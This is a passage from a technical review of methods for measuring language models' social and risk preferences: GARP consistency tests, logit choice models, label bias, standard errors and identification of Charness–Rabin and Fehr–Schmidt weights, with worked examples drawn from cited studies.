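Chen and colleagues then fitted the CES function to the runs and people with a CCEI of at least 0.95. The table compares the results with Andreoni and Miller's estimates for students who did not exactly match any pure type.

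| Chooser | Weight on the other (w) | Curvature (c) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| People in Chen and colleagues' sample | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students closest to selfish | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Students closest to equal payoffs | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Students closest to maximising the total | 0.42 | 0.67 |

These estimates imply that at a price of 1, GPT-3.5 would spend 48 percent of its budget on the other person, while the average person would spend 18 percent. At a price of 1/2, the shares would be 66 and 23 percent. GPT-3.5 was therefore more generous and more responsive to the price.

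This consistency fell when the task was presented differently. When Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit of payment instead of units per point, the average CCEI in the social version dropped to 0.698. When they replaced the free choice of a division with eleven listed options from the same line, it dropped to 0.871. People's consistency fell less under these changes. Chen and colleagues did not estimate weights in either condition, because they could no longer assume that the choices came from a well-behaved utility function.

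The second result matters for current experiments, which often use lists. Abels and colleagues, for example, include eight budget lines with eleven options each in their battery. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about today's models, but researchers can run the same check on any such list before fitting weights to the answers.

### Passing without revealing much

Some very simple habits satisfy GARP. For example, the choices of a model that always keeps everything fit a utility function equal to its own payoff. In the experiment with 50 budgets, only eight students had no violations, and all eight always kept everything.

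If a chooser never gives, its choices put only a loose limit on the weight it places on the other player's payoff. Under the Charness–Rabin function, a chooser who is ahead gives when the price of giving is below ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is that weight. If the lowest price on offer is 1/4, a chooser who never gives could have any ρ below 0.2.

A model that always equalises the payoffs also passes the consistency test. If prices range from 1/4 to 4, its choices imply only that ρ is above 0.8 and σ is below 0.2. In the CES function, they imply a very negative c. At such values w hardly affects the choice, so it cannot be determined from the data.

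A third habit is to split the points 50–50 regardless of prices. This passes the consistency test because a CES chooser with w = 1/2 and c near 0 would do the same. It would also pass an extra check that Chen and colleagues made to rule out choices clustered in one place. They computed the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities, which was −0.951 for GPT-3.5 in the social version. But a model that puts 50 points on each good automatically gets less of the more expensive one, so its correlation is exactly −1. The fitted curvature of 0.52 is better evidence that GPT-3.5 used the prices, since this habit would give a curvature of about zero.

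Lists of options can mislead in a similar way. If the options run from the most selfish to the most generous, a model that always answers "Option 1" looks perfectly selfish and perfectly consistent. Shuffling the list reveals the habit, because "Option 1" then stands for a different division each time.

Andrews recommends tests with more goods and more budgets than Chen and colleagues used. Such tests would tire people, but running them on a language model costs little money.

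### Consistency in moral opinions

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied GARP to opinions instead of payoffs. In October 2024, 39 models rated five statements from 0 to 5, including one about whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. After one round of rating the statements freely, each model faced 160 rounds in which it had to pick one of 100 listed sets of ratings. Within a round, all the sets satisfied the same linear constraint, so moving further on one statement meant moving less on the others.

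Each list was a random sample of the allowed sets, so a model's favourite could be missing and even a consistent chooser might violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Some models always answered "Option 1", which amounts to random choice because the lists were random.

Of the 39 models, two scored higher than 99 percent of their random counterparts, seven scored higher than 95 percent, and nine scored higher than 90 percent. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed at the 95 percent level by luck, so the answers have some structure. But most of the models could not be told apart from random choosers, and the lowest CCEI among the seven was only 0.333.

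Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal ratings, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, and described them as close to neutral. This is weak evidence of neutral opinions. The constraint kept ratings about two steps, on average, from one end of the scale or the other, so random answers would also average between 2 and 3.

### Six checks on twelve models

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment menus. Each option had an expected return and a level of risk, and the model answered with a single letter. They used six separate diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1, instead of GARP.

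| Diagnostic | Requirement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the listed letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical options are equally likely | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | An option with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c | 0.857 | 1.000 |
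| Continuity | As an option improves gradually from worse to better than another, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding an inferior third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models' choices were largely transitive, so the models could rank the investments in a mostly stable order. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

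The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Even Llama 3.1 (8B), which had the best reflexivity score, favoured one of two identical options by roughly 58 to 42, and most of the models almost always picked the option with the same letter. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, as Buchanan and Foster note, but it can decide a choice between options that are almost equally good.

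Adding an inferior third option also changed how models chose between the original two. Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds between those two, enough to move the probability of choosing one over the other from 50 percent to 94 or 6 percent. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the highest score, 0.920, which corresponds to a move from 50 to 54 percent.

This instability is a problem for structural estimation, which uses how often a model picks an option as well as which one it prefers. If adding an option that nobody should want changes the odds, it can also change the estimated precision. It can change the estimated weights too if the shift favours one kind of option.

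The investment menus involve no second person, so they do not show that choices about other people's payoffs are equally transitive. Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answer without reasoning first. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that reasoned more violated the axioms of expected utility less often.

### Testing choices that vary from one sample to the next

GARP treats every choice as final, but a model's sampled answer can differ from one draw to the next, so random variation alone can look like inconsistency. Suppose a model has a stable ranking of a over b over c and picks the higher-ranked option 90 percent of the time in each pair. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

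Repeating each question 100 times and taking the majority answer removes almost all of these accidental cycles. Buchanan and Foster define transitivity this way, by which option the model is more likely to choose. But 100 answers are too few when the model is nearly indifferent. If it has a 52 percent chance of choosing one option, the majority will favor the other about a third of the time, so a cycle among nearly equal options is weak evidence against a stable ranking.

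The order of the options needs a separate correction, because repetition does not remove a bias towards one letter. Buchanan and Foster show each menu twice, with the options swapped the second time, and estimate the preference as half the difference between the two log-odds of answering A. Suppose a model answers A 95 percent of the time in the first order and 73 percent in the second. The log-odds are about 3 and 1, which implies a preference of 1 for the option that came first in the first order and a bias of 2 towards the letter A. If the model answers A every time in both orders, sampling cannot recover the preference.

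In budget experiments, averaging across runs can hide what a model does. A model that keeps everything in half its runs and gives everything away in the other half has the same average as one that always splits its points evenly. It is safer to compute the CCEI separately for each complete run through the budgets, as Chen and colleagues did, and then compare the runs. They found similar scores at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, although almost 10 percent of responses at temperature 1 were invalid.

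The researcher can then compare these scores with those of two simulated groups, one that picks at random, as in Bronars's test, and one that follows the fitted utility function with the fitted amount of noise. If the real runs score well below the second group, noise of that kind cannot explain the violations, and the utility function is probably wrong or the model's preferences change between questions.

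Andrews would also mix different phrasings of the same budget into a single test and count contradictions between them as violations. This is stricter than most of the experiments above, which a model could pass by being consistent within one wording.

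## How are sampled choices turned into estimated weights?

An estimator finds the weights that predict answer shares closest to those observed in the samples. The decisions below involve no opponent. When there is an opponent, the choice rule also has to account for what each player expects the other to do.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

Suppose option A pays the chooser 6 and another person 4, while option B pays them 5 and 8. A Charness–Rabin chooser with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2 is ahead under A and behind under B, so

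- U(A) = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2
- U(B) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6

The logit choice rule converts utilities into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(λU*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(λU*ⱼ*),

where the sum runs over the options on the menu. With two options, only the difference in utility matters. At a precision of λ = 2, the chooser picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.4)), or about 69 percent. At λ = 0 the figure is 50 percent, and at λ = 10 it is 98 percent.

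The precision λ depends on the unit of payoff. If the prompt listed payoffs of 600 and 400 instead of 6 and 4, a precision of 0.02 would give the same probabilities as a precision of 2 does with the smaller numbers. Abels and colleagues measure utility in units of ten tokens, so a precision of 20 in their paper corresponds to 2 per token.

Precision can also change while the weights stay the same. If a cluttered layout lowers λ from 2 to 0.5, the share choosing B falls from 69 to 55 percent. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to people, who often seem more cautious when they choose between lotteries than when they state what each lottery is worth. In two collections of experiments, only 20 and 12 percent of the results differed statistically from what stable preferences plus noise could produce. But where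 the same people had given both kinds of answer, a test that explicitly modeled the noise rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups. Raw shares are therefore a poor guide to whether weights have changed, since they can both suggest false changes and hide real ones.

### The likelihood and its peak

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability of the observed answers under those weights. Suppose the model answers B in 69 of 100 samples and A in the other 31. The log-likelihood is then 69 ln P(B) + 31 ln P(A). The table shows how it changes with ρ when σ is fixed at 0.2 and λ at 2.

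| ρ | U(B) − U(A) | P(B) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | −63.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% | −61.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 77% | −63.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 83% | −68.0 |

The observed answers are most probable at 0.4, where they are about 1,600 times as probable as at 0.2 and about 440 times as probable as at 0.6.

This menu cannot determine σ as well, because ρ = 0.1 with σ = 0.4 gives the same difference in utility. The researcher therefore needs several menus. For any two-option menu, the Charness–Rabin function gives

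λ[U(B) − U(A)] = λΔx + λρΔa + λσΔb.

Each Δ is the value under B minus the value under A. The chooser's payoff is x. When the chooser is ahead, a is the other person's payoff minus the chooser's, and it is zero otherwise. The variable b is the same difference when the chooser is behind, and zero otherwise. In the example, Δx = −1, Δa = 2 and Δb = 3.

This is an ordinary logistic regression with three coefficients, λ, λρ and λσ. Dividing λρ and λσ by λ gives the two weights, ρ and σ. This works only because the weights on the two payoffs add up to one. Without some such normalisation, no data could separate the weights from the precision, λ.

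If menu *j* has *nⱼ* valid answers, *Yⱼ* of them B, and the candidate weights imply a probability *pⱼ* of B, the log-likelihood for all the menus is

Σ*ⱼ* [*Yⱼ* ln *pⱼ* + (*nⱼ* − *Yⱼ*) ln(1 − *pⱼ*)].

A numerical routine adjusts the coefficients until this sum stops rising. In a logistic regression, the sum has no lower peaks where the routine could get stuck, so the starting point does not matter. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses the same method to estimate what features of an option are worth to a language model. It does not use a mixed logit, in which the weights vary from person to person, because it attributes differences between one model's repeated answers to sampling noise rather than to stable differences between agents.

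The sharpness of the likelihood's peak determines the standard error. In the one-menu example, with σ and λ known, the standard error of ρ is 1/(2λ√(np(1 − p))), or 0.054 with 100 samples. The 95 percent interval is about 0.29 to 0.51. Quadrupling the sample halves the interval's width.

When λ is also estimated from the data, ρ is the estimate of λρ divided by the estimate of λ, and both are uncertain. The delta method approximates the standard error of ρ by treating the ratio as linear near the estimates. Suppose λ is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.2, λρ is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.15, and the two errors are uncorrelated. Then ρ is 0.4 with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.4² × 0.2²)/2 = 0.085. The approximation breaks down when λ is close to zero, because small errors in λ then cause large changes in ρ.

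### Why softmax sampling is a random utility model

In experiments on people, the logit rule is an assumption about unseen noise. But it holds exactly for a model that answers with a single token, which Buchanan and Foster prove as follows.

Take each token's logit *u*ᵢ (the score before the softmax) and add noise τε*ᵢ*, where τ is the sampling temperature. Each ε*ᵢ* is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which falls below a value *e* with probability exp(−exp(−*e*)). Token *i* has the highest total if every rival's draw is below ε*ᵢ* + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/τ. For a fixed ε*ᵢ*, the probability of this is a product with one Gumbel term per rival. Averaging over ε*ᵢ*, with the substitution *t* = exp(−ε*ᵢ*), leaves

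∫₀^∞ exp(−K*t*) d*t* = 1/K, where K = Σ*ⱼ* exp((*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ)/τ),

and 1/K is the softmax probability of token *i*. The temperature thus sets the scale of the noise.

The proof does not cover where the logits come from. To get from logits to weights, Buchanan and Foster assume that *u*ᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ, where V is the option's utility, κ converts utility into logits, and ζ is a shift shared by all options on a menu, so it cancels out. The precision is then λ = κ/τ. Halving the temperature τ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the example chooser's λ from 2 to 4 and its share of B answers from 69 to 83 percent, without changing its weights.

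Each model has its own precision, κ, even when all are sampled at the same temperature. At a temperature of 1, Buchanan and Foster's estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4.

The assumption that κ is the same on every menu held only roughly. Replacing the chosen menus with random ones from the same grid raised κ in all seven open-weight models, by 7 to 47 percent. The preference parameter, which is a ratio, changed by at most 12 percent. The estimated weights may therefore be more reliable than the estimated precision when the menus change.

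They apply this to risk, with V = μ − βR, where μ is an investment's expected return, R is its variance plus μ², and β is the degree of risk aversion. The softmax result also holds for social payoffs, since it doesn't depend on what the options are about. The regression carries over too, because the Charness–Rabin function is also linear in its weights. The CES function is not linear in its curvature, so fitting it takes a more general search. The evidence that logits follow a simple function of the numbers in the prompt does not carry over to social payoffs. A model could respond smoothly to returns and erratically to a stranger's payoff, so that needs a separate test.

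### Reading logits and counting answers

With an open-weight model, one run of the prompt gives the exact logits for A and B. The researcher computes the gap between the two logits for each menu and regresses the gaps on the payoff differences by least squares. The sampling temperature does not affect the estimates. Several tokens can stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space in front, so Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of those tokens.

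With a closed model, the researcher usually has to count sampled answers. Buchanan and Foster drew 20 per estimation menu. If the model chooses an option 69 percent of the time, 20 answers give an estimate of the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) with a standard error of about 0.5. If the true gap is 5 logits, there is an 87 percent chance that all 20 answers will be the same, and in that case the researcher cannot tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. Counting answers is therefore most informative on menus where the model is nearly indifferent, while logits can also be read on menus where it strongly prefers one option.

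Lowering the temperature does not help, because it hides how large the gap between the options is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against it for test scores and gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 shifts the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Sampling must also draw from the full set of tokens, because if unlikely tokens are discarded first, the choice frequencies no longer match the softmax probabilities.

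### What written reasoning changes

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the softmax still governs each token, but no single pair of logits describes the choice. As *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out, the probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning texts *z* that the model might write:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ*_z* P(*z* | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, *z*).

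Suppose 70 percent of a model's reasoning texts lead to B with 99 percent probability, and the other 30 percent lead to A with 99 percent probability. The model then answers B about 70 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.8. But a researcher who reads the logits at the end of one text will find a gap of 4.6 in favor of either A or B.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that answer probabilities can be heavily saturated (very close to 0 or 1) after a long reasoning text, and on some tests measures them 95 percent of the way through the text instead of at the end. This avoids some of the saturation, but the probabilities still depend on a single line of reasoning, so the method does not replace repeated sampling of whole responses.

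The logit rule is then an assumption again, as it is for people. It can match any split of choices on a single two-option menu, so testing it means checking whether one λ and one set of weights fit many menus at once.

Buchanan and Foster also asked four small models to reason before choosing. Precision rose in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), for example, it rose from 0.039 to 0.182. Estimated risk aversion fell by about 45 percent in two models and rose by about 25 percent in the other two. Weights estimated from a model's immediate answers may therefore not apply when it reasons first.

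### Lapses, labels and missing answers

Under the logit rule, serious mistakes are almost impossible. If A is better than B by 10 units of λU, the chooser picks B about once in 22,000 times. A single B answer, perhaps because the model misread a payoff, lowers the log-likelihood by 10 and drags down the estimate of λ for every menu. Abels and colleagues therefore add a lapse rate ε, the probability of picking an option at random:

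P(*i*) = (1 − ε) × (logit probability) + ε / (number of options).

With ε = 0.02 and two options, the same mistake has a probability of about 1 percent and lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6. Low precision produces errors mainly where the options are close in utility, while lapses are equally common on every menu. The two can be told apart only if some menus have an obviously better option.

A preference for a label needs a different term, because it pushes answers in one direction. Suppose the example model has a bias of 0.8 logits towards whichever option is labelled A. When the 5/8 payoffs are labelled B, this bias exactly cancels the model's preference for them, so the share of answers choosing them falls to 50 percent and the researcher estimates ρ as 0.2 instead of 0.4.

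Averaging the shares from the two orders of a menu does not remove the bias. With a bias of 3 logits, the model picks the 5/8 payoffs 10 percent of the time under one labelling and 98 percent under the other. The two shares average 54 percent, which implies a ρ of 0.24. Buchanan and Foster's correction, which uses log-odds instead of shares, recovers the correct gap of 0.8, and so does a regression with a constant for the label A.

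The constant is valid only if the bias is equally strong on every menu. In Buchanan and Foster's data, the estimated bias for Qwen 3 (8B) was +0.30 logits on one set of menus and −0.97 on another, so correcting each pair of mirrored menus separately is safer. Reasoning made the bias larger in all four models that used it, even after dividing the bias by the increased κ.

Invalid answers do little harm when they are unrelated to the payoffs. In the softmax, probability that goes to other tokens leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, so Buchanan and Foster drop these answers and report their frequency separately. But if a model refuses mostly when an option hurts the other person, dropping the refusals removes the menus that are most informative about its concern for others. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids a related mistake, treating refusal as perfect consistency,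 by recording variability as undefined instead of zero when refusals leave fewer than two valid answers. In a choice experiment, the researcher can report the refusal rate for each menu or treat refusing as a third option with its own utility.

### Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian fitting

Maximum likelihood returns the single set of weights that best fits the choices. It fails when some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, because a higher λ then always fits better and its estimate grows without limit. This can easily happen with a language model that gives the same answer every time.

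A Bayesian fit multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which is a distribution over the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The result, called the posterior, gives the range of values that remain plausible. Abels and colleagues use a uniform prior on the preference weights, a prior on 1/λ that favours fairly precise choices, and a prior on the lapse rate with a mean of 20 percent. They draw thousands of parameter sets from the posterior and report the median and a 95 percent interval. If a model always makes the same choice in a given game, λ stays finite, but its value comes largely from the prior.

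Their battery mixes instruments of very different lengths, so they also weight the choices to keep the longest price lists from dominating the fit. They treat all answers as independent given the parameters, even when the model filled in a whole list in one conversation. If one answer in the list influenced the next, the intervals are too narrow.

Simulation is a useful check on any such program. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choosers with known parameters facing uncertain outcomes and tested whether a Bayesian logit model could recover those parameters. The model estimated precision well but provided little information about the choosers' beliefs and utilities. It still passed a standard calibration test, which checks whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, but not whether it is small.

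Buchanan and Foster ran a similar check on a real model by training Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen level of risk aversion. Their estimates came close, at 0.00456 and 0.000087 for targets of 0.0045 and 0.0001. They write that both targets lie within the 95 percent intervals, but the targets are about 3.5 and 4 printed standard errors away from the estimates. The training may have missed its targets slightly, or the standard errors may be too small.

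### What the standard errors leave out

Sampling one prompt repeatedly doesn't show how the response would change under another wording. In the example, 10,000 samples would shrink the standard error of ρ to 0.005, even if rephrasing the question typically moved ρ by 0.1.

Suppose the effect of wording on ρ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and we want to estimate the average ρ over all reasonable wordings.

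| Design | Total samples | Standard error from sampling alone | Standard error including wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 samples | 100 | 0.054 | 0.114 |
| 1 wording, 10,000 samples | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 10 wordings, 10 samples each | 100 | 0.054 | 0.063 |

Ten wordings with 100 samples in total do better than one wording with 10,000.

The effect of wording varies by task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that answers to differently worded versions of a question disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same version. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in studies of safety and ideology. But in the safety study, the main cause was the choice of judge model, and wording alone accounted for less than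 0.5 percent of the variance. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies every factor to find which ones matter before spending the full budget.

A similar problem arises when the fitted function is inaccurate for a particular menu. It might predict 69 percent when the true share is 80 percent, perhaps because the model tends to choose round numbers. All 100 answers to that menu share this deviation, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence about ρ. *GYROval* (2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to language models. The formula multiplies the variance by 1 + c(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per menu and c is the correlation between them. With 100 answers and a correlation of only 0.1, the correct standard error is 3.3 times the one that assumes independent answers.

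Clustered standard errors correct for this by summing the errors within each menu and then treating the menus as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

How to define a cluster depends on how the researcher varied the wording. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them into one cluster. This works if each menu has its own paraphrases. But choice experiments usually use the same few templates for every menu, so a template that makes the language model more generous does so on every menu. Clustering by menu alone does not account for that shared shift. The researcher then has to cluster by both menu and template, or use the mixed logit in a new way, with weights that vary randomly between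 templates.

Both remedies need many templates. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time. With only three templates, printing the three estimates side by side is more informative. For Llama 3.1 (8B), Buchanan and Foster's three wordings gave risk-aversion estimates of 0.0091, 0.0002 and 0.0058, with standard errors no higher than 0.0004.

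## When do the choices determine the weights?

More answers reduce the standard error of an estimate, but they cannot distinguish between two sets of weights that predict exactly the same choices. Economists call a parameter identified if only one value would fit unlimited data from the menus in use. Whether the weights are identified depends only on the menus and the model of choice, so a researcher can check it with algebra before collecting any answers.

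### Choices reveal only precision times weights

Suppose a chooser puts a weight wₓ on its own payoff, wᵧ on the other person's payoff and wᵣ on complying with a rule. The logit rule multiplies utility by the precision λ before converting it into choice probabilities. Multiplying all three weights by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves every product of λ and a weight unchanged, so the probability of every option also stays the same. Choices therefore cannot distinguish weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with λ = 2 from weights of 6 and 4 with λ = 0.2.

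The researcher has to fix the scale by convention, which economists call a normalisation. Abels and colleagues, who set out this argument in their supplement, make the sizes of the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to one. They could equally have set the weight on money to one, which would make the other weights exchange rates with money. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 with λ = 2 predict the same choices as weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 with λ = 1. In the second form, the weight of 0.5 on equality means the chooser will give up half a token of money to close the payoff gap by one token.

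When weights must add up to one, a higher weight on the environment leaves less for money and equality, so part of any negative correlation between estimated weights comes from this constraint. Abels and colleagues report exchange rates when those are what they want to measure. They also use the same unit of utility for every scenario. Rescaling each scenario to its own range of outcomes would discard information about the strength of preferences.

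A normalisation fails if the quantity it fixes is really zero. In the Charness–Rabin function, the weights on the two payoffs add up to one. A purely competitive chooser with U = x − y has weights that add up to zero, and no rescaling can make them add up to one. The fit would push λ towards zero and both ρ and σ towards minus infinity. A random chooser also has a λ near zero, but its λρ is near zero too, while the competitive chooser's is clearly negative.

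Changing the sampling temperature does not solve the problem, because it rescales λ without changing the weights. Buchanan and Foster suggest doing so only to check that the estimated weights stay the same.

### The rank condition

On a menu with two options, the log-odds of choosing B over A are

ln[P(B)/P(A)] = λwₓΔx + λwᵧΔy + λwᵣΔr.

Each Δ is again the value under B minus the value under A, and r is 1 for an option that complies with the rule and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, the researcher knows the left-hand side for every menu. The unknowns are the three products, which form a vector θ. If each menu's differences form one row of a matrix D, the equations for all the menus are Dθ = ℓ, where ℓ lists the log-odds.

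If two different vectors both solve these equations, their difference v satisfies Dv = 0. Conversely, if some nonzero v satisfies Dv = 0, adding it to θ changes none of the log-odds. The choices therefore determine θ exactly when no nonzero v satisfies Dv = 0, which means that D has full column rank. That rank is three here, so we need at least three menus whose rows are linearly independent.

The table below shows a case where the choices fail to determine the weights, and how to fix it. Both choosers put a weight of 1 on their own payoff and have λ = 0.02. The first chooser puts a weight of 0.3 on the other person's payoff and none on the rule, while the second puts 120 on the rule and none on the other person's payoff.

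| Menu | Δx | Δy | Δr | P(B), cares about the other | P(B), follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 400 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | −50 | 400 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | −100 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 12% |

On the first two menus, complying with the rule always gives the other person 400 more, so a weight of 120 on the rule has the same effect as a weight of 0.3 on the other person. More menus of this kind would not distinguish a chooser with the first weight from one with the second. The third menu distinguishes them because it has the same payoffs as the first, but the rule no longer applies. With all three menus, the matrix D has full rank.

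Some menus add no new information, so counting menus doesn't show whether the choices determine the weights. When Δr is 0, for example, doubling every payoff only doubles the row. The three pairwise choices among three options give at most two independent rows, because the difference between the first and third options is the sum of the other two differences. In general, *k* options give at most *k* − 1 independent rows, whether the chooser sees them in pairs or all at once.

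Swapping the labels A and B reverses the signs of a row, which adds no information about payoffs but does separate a label bias from the weights. If the option that follows the rule is B on every menu, Δr always equals 1, and a preference for the letter B cannot be distinguished from a weight on the rule. When payoffs depend on an opponent's move, the chooser's expectations about that move are also unknown.

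### Three menus for the Charness–Rabin weights

For the Charness–Rabin function, the log-odds are λΔx + λρΔa + λσΔb, where a is the payoff gap when the chooser is ahead and b is the gap when the chooser is behind. If the chooser is never behind under any option, b is always zero, so its column in D is all zeros and σ could have any value. If the chooser is never ahead, the same is true of ρ. The menus therefore have to include options that put the chooser ahead and options that put the chooser behind, and three of the menus must have linearly independent rows in D.

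Three of Charness and Rabin's menus meet both requirements. The table shows their payoffs, in hundreds, and what someone with λ = 2, ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1 would choose.

| Left or Right | Δx | Δa | Δb | Log-odds of Right | P(Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/2 or 6/6 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 4/4 or 3.75/7.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 6/3 or 5/7 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 69% |

The determinant of the three rows is −5, which is nonzero, so the equations have one solution. Solving them gives λ = 2, λρ = 0.8 and λσ = 0.2, which recovers the original weights.

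Larger batteries often reach full rank only when their tests are pooled. Abels and colleagues gave language models a battery in which no single test determines all the weights, so they combined fifteen tests. Pooling requires assuming that the weights, the precision and the lapse rate are the same in every test. If each two-option menu had its own precision, every new menu would add an unknown as well as an equation, and the answers would show only which option the model preferred.

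### Why the ordinary dictator game is not enough

In the ordinary dictator game, the chooser divides a fixed pot. Measure payoffs as shares of the pot, and let *p* be the share given away. The Fehr–Schmidt function, with guilt β and envy α, then becomes

- for gifts up to half: U = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p
- for gifts above half: U = (1 − p) − α(2p − 1) = (1 + α) − (1 + 2α)p

For two gifts of up to half, the log-odds of choosing one over the other depend only on λ(2β − 1) and the difference in *p*. For two gifts above half, they depend only on λ(1 + 2α) and the difference in *p*. Even unlimited data would determine only λ(2β − 1) and λ(1 + 2α), which are not enough to find the three unknowns α, β and λ.

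Suppose the data show that λ(2β − 1) = 4 and λ(1 + 2α) = 20. Then for any λ, β = 1/2 + 2/λ and α = 10/λ − 1/2 fit perfectly. The table lists three such choosers. The last two columns give the probability that each would give away a tenth of the pot instead of keeping everything, when those are the only two options. The other person receives either the amount given or twice that amount.

| λ | Guilt β | Envy α | Other receives 0.1 | Other receives 0.2 |
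|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% | 83% |

If they could give any multiple of a tenth of the pot in the ordinary game, all three would give half about 34 percent of the time and nothing about 5 percent of the time. The data still limit the parameters. If envy cannot be negative and guilt cannot exceed 1, λ must lie between 4 and 20, which puts guilt between 0.6 and 1 and envy between 0 and 2.

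Changing the size of the pot does not help determine the weights. Each token given takes one token from the chooser and narrows or widens the gap by two, whatever the size of the pot. A larger pot therefore only multiplies the rows that D already contains.

Changing the price of giving does help determine the weights. If the chooser pays *q* for each unit the other person receives, each unit received narrows the gap by 1 + *q* and raises the log-odds by λ[β(1 + *q*) − *q*]. This increase is λ(2β − 1) at a price of 1 and λ(1.5β − 0.5) at a price of 1/2. For the middle chooser in the table, these equal 4 and 5.5. Only λ = 10 and β = 0.7 fit both values, and α = 0.5 then follows from the gifts above half.

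This problem affects published estimates for language models. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted guilt (their α), envy (their β) and noise (their λ, the inverse of precision) to dictator offers from nine open-weight models. They varied the size of the pot but not the price of giving. For Mistral Small 3.1, they report the equivalent of a guilt of 1.53, an envy of 2.09 and a precision of 3.4. Under their own likelihood, a guilt of 0.70 with no envy and a precision of 17.7 fits exactly as well.

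Cook and colleagues conclude that eight of the nine models dislike inequality more than people do, citing human averages of about 0.42 for guilt and 0.49 for envy. These models' offers support the conclusion about guilt, because they imply a value above 1/2, but not the one about envy, because they are consistent with no envy. The eight printed guilt values are also all above 1, which the offers don't require. A value above 1 would mean that a model that has more money than the other player would destroy some of its own just to narrow the gap.

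The problem is not visible in the printed standard errors, which for Mistral Small 3.1 are between 0.03 and 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. Cook and colleagues computed them by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to resampled data. If the fitting routine starts from the same values each time, it may stop at nearly the same point among the many that fit equally well, making the estimates look precise.

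### When a model always makes the same choice

Cook and colleagues could not obtain estimates for Google's Gemma 3, which offered nothing in every one of their dictator games. When every answer is the same, a higher λ always fits better, which statisticians call separation. Suppose a model gives 100 identical answers to a two-option menu, and let *d* be the utility of the chosen option minus that of the other. The log-likelihood is −31.3 when λ*d* = 1, −0.67 when λ*d* = 5 and −0.005 when λ*d* = 10.

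The choices still give a set of inequalities, since each one implies that the chosen option has at least as much utility as the others. Gemma 3 offers nothing every time, which is best when 2β − 1 is zero or less, so its choices imply that its guilt, β, is at most 1/2. Cook and colleagues infer that its dislike of inequality is quite low, but a model with the human average of 0.42 would make the same choices if its precision were high enough.

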